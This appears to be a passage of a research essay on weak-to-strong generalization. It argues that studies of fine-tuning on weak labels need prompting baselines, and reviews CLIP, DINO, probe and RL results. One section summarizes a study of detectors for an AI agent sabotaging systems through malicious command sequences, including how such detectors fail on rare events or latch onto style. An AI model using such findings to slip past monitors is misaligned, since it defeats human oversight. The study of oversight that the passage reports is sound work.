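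Before the first adjustment, the student is identical to the zero-shot classifier. The obvious baseline is therefore the student's own starting accuracy, but Li and colleagues don't include it in their tables. They only remark that zero-shot CLIP does worse on QuickDraw, a set of rough drawings from an online game. The tables do allow a comparison with a standard linear classifier, which trains on the same weak labels but doesn't start from the text vectors:

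| Image style | Weak supervisor | Linear classifier | Class prototypes | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.2% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 74.3% |
| Infographics | 31.7% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 50.8% |
| Paintings | 67.9% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| QuickDraw | 46.7% | 48.2% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| Photographs | 85.1% | 83.7% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Sketches | 52.3% | 59.9% | 64.0% | 66.6% |

Class prototypes perform best on every style except QuickDraw, where the zero-shot classifier is a poor starting point. This suggests that much of their lead comes from knowledge already in CLIP's text vectors. The text vectors can't explain all of it, though, because another method that trains part of the text prompt while keeping the category names reached only 36.0% on infographics.

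The supervisor's accuracy also had surprisingly little effect on the student's. On clip art, five supervisors ranged from 51.3% to 69.5%, but the students trained with class prototypes all scored between 71.8% and 72.5%. Either the supervisors' errors largely cancelled out in training, or the zero-shot classifier was already about as accurate as the students. If it was, the weak labels added almost nothing, and a single zero-shot run would have shown this.

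Other image models have no prompting baseline. Burns and colleagues tested DINO models, which learn from images without labels or captions. These models can't read text, so a prompt can't tell them what the categories are. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. Linear classifiers trained on AlexNet's labels reached 60.7% with the smaller DINO model and 64.2% with the larger one, for PGRs of 58% and 42%. The labels were essential because they supplied the list of categories and matched images to each, even though many of the matches were wrong.

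### When another feature stands out

Correctness may not be the most obvious difference between answers in real data. In a February 2026 paper, Canavan and colleagues built datasets with this problem and tested zero-shot, random-label, bootstrapped and correct-label prompts on them. They also tested probes, which are linear classifiers applied to a model's internal features.

In one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B sees two solutions to a GSM8K problem and judges which is more correct. The researchers added a remark that a professor had given the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. Although this remark was no guide to which solution was right, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2.

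Stating the task clearly doesn't solve the problem. The researchers asked the model whether each statement in LIAR, a dataset of statements by politicians and other public figures, was factually correct. With prompts without correct labels, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the question was about political leaning instead, the answers matched the leaning, as they should. Political leaning was apparently more salient to the model than truth.

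The results were much the same for online comments. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods gave answers that matched its toxicity about as well as its explicitness, or better. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception, so reusing the model's predictions can sometimes strengthen the right feature, though it didn't on LIAR.

Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so their results don't show that training on weak labels would do better than prompting. It might, because training can use many more labels. Suppose a supervisor judges the accuracy of political statements correctly 65% of the time, its errors are unrelated to which side made the statement, and half of each side's statements are true. A student that judges by accuracy then agrees with 65% of the weak labels, while one that judges by politics agrees with 50%. That difference is less than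 one label in a five-label prompt but 300 labels in a training set of 2,000, which should be enough to push the student towards accuracy.

This advantage disappears if the supervisor's errors also follow politics. A supervisor who tends to believe their own side provides thousands of labels that partly confirm the wrong rule. The confidence loss may not protect against this, since the student's predictions may already follow the wrong feature. Canavan and colleagues note that confidence losses resemble some of the unsupervised methods they tested.

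### Rare cases and questions without an answer

Unsupervised methods often assume that right and wrong answers are about equally common, which is false for rare events such as an AI agent sabotaging a computer system. To test this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run harmless stand-in malware. They raised the share of safe sequences among the unlabelled examples from 50% to 99% and 100%, and scored methods by ROC AUC.

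The imbalance can't affect a zero-shot prompt, which doesn't use these examples, but it can affect random-label and bootstrapped prompts. If every available sequence is safe, any example labelled "malicious" in the prompt is mislabelled. When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, the only method without correct labels for the task to score above 0.75 was a probe trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

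Scores were low even with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to other salient features, such as length. A weaker model also wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A detector could respond to that model's style rather than to malice, so the scores may not carry over to other data.

Finally, some questions have no correct answer. The researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, for instance about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give opinions scores near the middle. To measure this, they used

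$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

where *G* are the scores for mathematics, *P* are the scores for opinions, and μ stands for their averages. The result is 1 if all opinions get the average mathematics score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

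Every method without correct labels scored below 0.6, although some reached an ROC AUC above 0.8 on mathematics. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means that the scores for opinions are about 82% as spread out as those for mathematics. The methods were therefore almost as confident about opinions as about mathematics. Bootstrapped prompting came to classify all politically liberal answers as correct, possibly because a slight initial preference for them grew over the rounds.

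The correct-label prompt marked opinions as "indeterminate", which shows the model that some questions have no answer. A weak supervisor could similarly give opinions a probability near 0.5, and a student could learn this from soft labels. Whether this would happen is unknown, because this part of the study also had no weak-label arm.

### Better method by task property

| Task property | Better method | Strength of evidence |
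|---|---|---|
| Format familiar from pretraining (chess) | Prompting in some cases where the supervisor is much weaker; probably training with a closer supervisor | Moderate: a direct comparison across model sizes, but in one model family |
| Unstated preferences (chatbot replies) | Training, in theory | Weak: PGR was only about 10%, with no prompting baseline |
| Hard questions, with correct labels for easier ones | Few-shot prompting with easy examples looks promising | Fairly strong for ARC, weak for other datasets; no comparison with weak-label fine-tuning |
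| Images, with a model that accepts text (CLIP) | Unknown | Weak: no zero-shot accuracy for comparison |
| Images, with a model that doesn't accept text (DINO) | Training | Strong, because prompting is impossible |
| A feature more salient than truth | Unknown; training might help if the supervisor's errors don't follow that feature | Good evidence that prompts fail, none on weak-label fine-tuning |
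| One label much rarer than the other | Unknown | Moderate evidence that prompts do poorly, none on weak-label fine-tuning |
| Questions without a correct answer | Unknown | One artificial dataset on which prompts were overconfident; no weak-label fine-tuning |

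## What a strong prompting baseline shows about added knowledge

A student that beats its weak supervisor may have learned something new from the weak labels, or it may have gained the ability in pretraining and needed the labels only to identify the task. PGR can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't measure what the student could do before fine-tuning.

The student can reach its zero-shot accuracy without the supervisor. Only the accuracy that training adds beyond that could come from knowledge in the weak labels, and even that gain may have another cause.

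### Recomputing PGR against a prompt

Here is an invented example, in which the prompted student is scored with the same PGR formula as the trained one:

| Model | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 60% | 0 |
| Student, zero-shot prompt | 70% | 0.50 |
| Student, prompt with five weak labels | 74% | 0.70 |
| Student, fine-tuned on weak labels | 76% | 0.80 |
| Strong ceiling | 80% | 1 |

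A PGR of 0.80 makes it look as if weak-label training did most of the work. But a plain instruction already covers half of the gap. Training closes 6 of the 10 points between the zero-shot prompt and the ceiling, a share of 0.60. It closes only 2 of the 6 points between the prompt with weak labels and the ceiling, a share of 0.33. When a study reports PGR for both the trained and the prompted student, a reader can work out this share without knowing the accuracies:

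$$\text{share closed above the prompt} = \frac{\text{PGR}_{\text{trained}} - \text{PGR}_{\text{prompted}}}{1 - \text{PGR}_{\text{prompted}}}$$

For the prompt with weak labels, this gives (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.33 again.

The 0.60 includes everything that training adds to an instruction, including practice with the format and a better decision threshold, while the 0.33 includes only what thousands of weak labels add to a prompt with five examples. Neither number measures how much of the improvement is added knowledge. If five examples with random labels also brought the student to 74%, then 4 of the 6 points gained over the zero-shot prompt would require no information from the supervisor.

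A better prompt leaves a smaller gap, so noise matters more. Suppose that on a 1,000-question test, the trained student gets 80 questions right that the prompted student misses, and the prompted student gets 60 right that the trained student misses. The trained student is then 2 points ahead, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 4.3 points, so it may not be better. When a model samples its answers, its score also varies between runs. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the same untrained model scored from about 8.2% to 10.3% on 120 competition problems.

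### What the prompting score leaves open

A high prompting score shows that the knowledge was available to the student, but not that training drew on it. A student might learn a pattern from the weak labels even though pretraining had already taught it that pattern and a prompt would have brought it out. This makes no difference to someone who only wants accurate answers, but it matters for finding out whether weak labels could teach a model something that pretraining didn't.

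The prompted and trained students can also have similar accuracy but get very different questions right. If the prompted student gets 74 of 100 questions right and the trained one gets 76, they may share all 74 correct answers or as few as 50. If they share only 50, the trained student has gained 26 right answers and lost 24, so training has changed it a great deal even though its accuracy rose by only two points. A researcher has to compare the two students question by question to see how much their answers differ.

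A low prompting score is harder to interpret, because the prompt may simply be bad. A stray space or an unfamiliar label word can be enough to lower it. Even a good prompt can fail to bring out what a base model knows about an unfamiliar task. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, give an example from medicine, where a model has to diagnose patients from their history, examinations and test results. Base models did poorly when they faced the task directly. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its own sampled answers, in two stages:

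1. Reward the model for answering a single labelled example correctly.
2. Let the model answer the benchmark's questions many times, and reward answers that match its own majority vote.

After this training, accuracy was comparable to human doctors'. The method used a single correct label, which can hardly have taught a model medicine, so the low initial scores must have come largely from unfamiliarity with the task.

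Training can beat prompting even without a supervisor, so if a student trained on weak labels does better than a prompted one, the gain may come from training itself. Training the student on its own labels is a useful control for this.

The examples in a few-shot prompt complicate the inference too, because correct labels carry information. Five correct yes-or-no labels can be enough to identify one rule out of 32. So if a prompt with five correct labels matches the trained student, the student may still have lacked the rule before seeing the prompt and worked it out from the examples. Weak labels carry far less information, at most about 0.15 bits in total for five labels from a supervisor that is right 60% of the time with random errors. In the invented example, the rise from 70% to 74% therefore probably comes from the format and the inputs rather than from the supervisor's knowledge.

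The strong ceiling may also include things the student learned from the correct labels it was trained on. Accuracy can keep rising as a model trains on more of them, as it did by about 10 points on the full GSM8K and Alpaca datasets. Part of the gap between a prompt and the ceiling may then be knowledge the student didn't have before training, which a better prompt couldn't elicit.

### Between eliciting and teaching

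A student can also know most of what a task requires and still lack an essential piece. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse this case mathematically. Inputs are *d*-dimensional vectors, and the right score for the task depends on a single direction in that space. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search to a smaller, *s*-dimensional subspace but hasn't identified the direction. The weak supervisor has approximately learned the direction, and the student finds it by training on the supervisor's outputs.

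The number of training steps grows roughly as *s*^(3/2) and doesn't depend on *d*. With *d* = 10,000 dimensions and a subspace of *s* = 100, this is about 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A standard method that starts without the subspace needs about *d*³ steps, or a trillion, in the easiest case the theory covers. Pretraining therefore removes the need for nearly all of these steps. Yet before weak-label training, the student's neurons point in random directions within the subspace, and their typical overlap with the correct direction is only about 0.1.

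Awano and Suzuki call this elicitation, although the direction comes from the supervisor. An untrained student of this kind would do badly on the task, so a student can score low with prompting even if it has already learned almost everything it needs. The theory doesn't include prompts, and its models are two-layer networks, which the researchers tested on synthetic data. It also makes the generous assumption that the student trains on inputs drawn mostly from the right subspace.

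Burns and colleagues found some evidence of how training on weak labels changes a language model's internal features. They trained linear classifiers on these features to see how easily the right answer could be read from them. With correct labels, the classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the classifiers on correct ones, the classifiers averaged 78%.

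Weak-label training had thus closed 60% of the gap between the two methods, even though many of its labels were wrong. The linear classifier was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers, so the student's features had evidently come to represent the right concept more clearly than its outputs showed. The experiment doesn't establish whether the concept was new to the model. A useful control would put a task instruction before each input and train the same linear classifier on the untrained model's features. If that classifier also reached 78%, a prompt would have the same effect on the features as weak-label training.

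### Splitting the test questions

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for added knowledge in individual answers. They trained students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with about 1 to 3 billion. They used 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks from the original study, and trained all students with the confidence loss.

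For each pair, they also fine-tuned the strong model on correct labels. They then sorted the test questions by whether this ceiling model and the weak supervisor were right:

| Which model is right | Share of test questions | Accuracy of the weakly trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 76.3% | About 97% |
| Only the ceiling model | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| Neither | 10.8% | About 12% |

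The shares follow from the average accuracies of 79.2% for the supervisor and 86.3% for the ceiling model. At least one of the two was right on 89.2% of questions.

Goel and colleagues attribute the 71.9% to elicitation, because the supervisor was wrong on these questions and the student must have relied on its own knowledge. They attribute the 42.2% to knowledge transferred from the supervisor, because the ceiling model, which they use to measure the student's own knowledge, got these questions wrong.

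Even on this reading, the transferred knowledge accounts for little of the student's accuracy. Multiplying each share by the student's accuracy gives about 7.2 points for questions that only the ceiling model gets right, and 1.2 points for those that only the supervisor gets right. (These are approximations, because the shares and accuracies are averages over tasks.)

The 42.2% could also come from variation between training runs. Goel and colleagues found that 10–11% of predictions change when they train a model on a different random half of the data, and they use this to explain the 12% in the last row. The 42.2% is much higher, but the 10–11% is an average over all questions, most of which are easy, and predictions change much more often on questions that a model gets wrong.

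Suppose two ceiling models are each right on 86.3% of questions and disagree on 11%. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. Since they are equally accurate, each is right in half of these cases, or 5.5% of all questions. The first model is wrong on 13.7% of questions, so the second gets 5.5 / 13.7, or about 40%, of those questions right. The second model has never seen a weak label, yet its score on these questions is close to the 42.2% that was supposed to show transfer.

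The supervisor may still influence the student. The second ceiling model would have to get at least 24% of the questions in the last row right, even if it got every question in the third row right, while the weakly trained student gets only about 12%. The student probably follows the supervisor's errors on some of these questions, and it may also follow the supervisor's correct answers. The calculation is rough, since the 10–11% covers supervisors as well as students, and the rate may differ between tasks. Still, runs vary enough that the 42.2% alone isn't enough to show that knowledge was transferred.

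On the training questions, for which the student had seen the weak labels, it correctly answered about 59% of those that only the supervisor got right and 56% of those that only the ceiling model got right. It adopted more of the supervisor's correct answers, and more of its mistakes, than it did on the test questions. Much of what it copied evidently didn't carry over to new questions.

A prompted control would make the split more informative. Goel and colleagues report an initial accuracy of 75.1% for the student, but they measured it after training a classifier layer on top of the model, not with a prompt. The untrained student could answer the same test questions with a good prompt, and its accuracy could go in another column of the table:

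- If the prompted student also gets about 42% right where only the supervisor is right, there is no need to assume that knowledge was transferred. If it gets 15%, weak-label training did add correct answers there, though variation between runs could still explain some of them.
- If the prompted student gets about 72% right where only the ceiling model is right, training was no better than a prompt at eliciting knowledge. If it gets much less, training brought out knowledge that the prompt didn't.

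Comparing supervisors would test transfer more directly. The test would use questions that supervisor A gets right and supervisor B gets wrong. If knowledge passes through the labels, a student trained on A's labels should do better on these questions than the same student trained on B's. Both versions of the student answer the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. Goel and colleagues trained each student with four supervisors, so their saved predictions should be enough for this test.

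Their other evidence for transfer is that students gained more on tasks where their initial errors differed from the supervisor's. To measure how similar two models' errors are, they extend a score called error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. With accuracies of 79.2% and 75.1%, *c*_exp is about 0.65. If *c*_obs is 0.80, *k* is about 0.43. The extended version also uses the models' probabilities.

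The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. The remaining correlation is statistically significant, and either transfer or poor elicitation could explain it. A student that isn't yet doing the intended task makes errors that have little to do with the supervisor's, and it gains a lot once training makes the task clear. Measuring similarity with a well-prompted student would help separate the two explanations.

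Goel and colleagues also tried three other supervisors but removed them from the analysis. On some tasks, these supervisors were less accurate than the initial student, and training on their labels made the student worse. The supervisor in the invented example above is likewise less accurate than the prompted student, which is when a prompting baseline matters most.

### The pretraining leakage objection

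Burns and colleagues are cautious about strong prompting results because many of their tasks probably occurred in the pretraining data in some form, such as questions on online forums. They think it highly likely that the data contained simple science questions like those in SciQ. A future superhuman model might have abilities that no person has demonstrated in writing. It would have acquired them indirectly, for instance through reinforcement learning, and they might be harder to elicit.

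This pretraining leakage could make all of Burns and colleagues' results too optimistic, including those for weak-label training. But they conjecture that it helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt should work especially well when the model assigns a high probability to the task appearing in text. If so, prompting results on today's benchmarks are a poorer guide to future models than fine-tuning results.

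The formula from the section on model size shows how this could happen. Leakage can raise both what the student knows, *k*, and how often a prompt gets it to do the right task, *r*. It helps fine-tuning only by raising *k*, since fine-tuning brings *r* close to 1 anyway. The large imaginary student in that section reached 86% with a prompt and 78% with weak-label training. If it knew as much but the task were unfamiliar, so that *r* was 0.4 instead of 0.9, it would reach 66% with a prompt, 12 points below weak-label training.

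The objection concerns predictions about future models and doesn't change what a prompting baseline shows about the current experiment. If a prompt matches weak-label training on SciQ, the student already had the knowledge to perform that well, and leakage would only explain where that knowledge came from. Pointing to leakage therefore doesn't defend the claim that the weak labels taught the student science.

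### Images without a prompt

To show that weak-label training can work without this kind of leakage, Burns and colleagues ran their experiment with AlexNet as the supervisor and the DINO image models as students. AlexNet labelled 40,000 images from ImageNet, a large set of categorized photographs. The researchers used these labels to train a linear classifier on DINO's features, leaving DINO unchanged, and tested the classifier on another 10,000 images.

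| DINO model | AlexNet | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% |

Both students beat AlexNet, so a student can improve on its supervisor even when its pretraining contained no examples of people doing the task.

DINO can't be prompted, so AlexNet had to supply the categories. Since DINO's features stayed the same, the ability to tell the images apart must have come from pretraining. Both the categories and this ability were necessary, so the experiment isn't purely teaching or purely elicitation.

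It also can't test whether leakage favours prompting, since it includes no prompted model. It shows only that weak-label training doesn't depend on leaked labels. A linear classifier on fixed image features is also very different from a language model whose weights all change in training.

### Evidence on the leakage conjecture since 2023

Burns and colleagues left testing their conjecture to future work, and nobody appears to have published a direct test. It would need to compare prompting with weak-label training on tasks with different amounts of leakage. The cleanest design would pretrain two copies of a model, one on data without any text that resembles the task. If the conjecture is right, removing that text should lower the prompting score more than the fine-tuning score. The experiment would be expensive because prompting only becomes competitive in large models.

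*Task Contamination* (2023) provides indirect evidence. It searched the instruction data used to fine-tune LLaMA into Alpaca and Vicuna for examples of the test tasks. On tasks with more than one such example, both models did better than LLaMA when prompted. A few training examples can therefore raise prompting scores, though general practice at following instructions may also have contributed.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) come closer to the conjecture in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They study how developers use knowledge of evaluation tasks when training models, which is different from training on the test questions themselves. On MMLU, newer models seemed more accurate than older ones with the same pretraining compute. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where the researchers work, this advantage disappeared after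 they adjusted for training on the test task. Wang and Heckel describe the method as training every model on the task before testing it.

If familiarity with the task explains the newer models' lead, it raised their scores more before this extra training than after it. Burns and colleagues predicted this pattern. However, the models being compared also differ in other ways, and the extra training didn't use labels from a weak supervisor.

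Fine-tuning beat prompting for most models on the invented languages of Ghosh and colleagues, which also supports the conjecture. But the conjecture is about tasks that a model has learned to do without having seen anyone do them, and an invented grammar isn't such a task. Overall, the evidence makes the conjecture plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effect is or whether it would reverse the ranking of prompting and weak-label training.

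### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Researchers who use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning face the same question about what training adds. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on the subject and argue that most underreported the untrained model's accuracy. One of the papers reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, starting from about 49% on a mathematics test, gained 21.4 points from random rewards and 28.8 points from correct ones. Chandak and colleagues put the starting accuracy at about 64%, which would remove some 15 points from each gain, although a better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too. They say that training should at least beat few-shot prompting, which requires no training. When Wang and Heckel gave base models and their fine-tuned versions the same two-stage training, an average gap of 27 points nearly vanished, but models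 trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept their lead. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, replacing fewer than 5% of the tokens in a base model's solutions recovered 85–100% of the gain from reinforcement learning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) recounts earlier studies which found that the base model overtakes the trained one if both get many attempts at each problem. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), however, applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from pretraining, which raised both accuracy on a single attempt and the chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts. The improvement over 32 attempts is hard to explain if training only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce.
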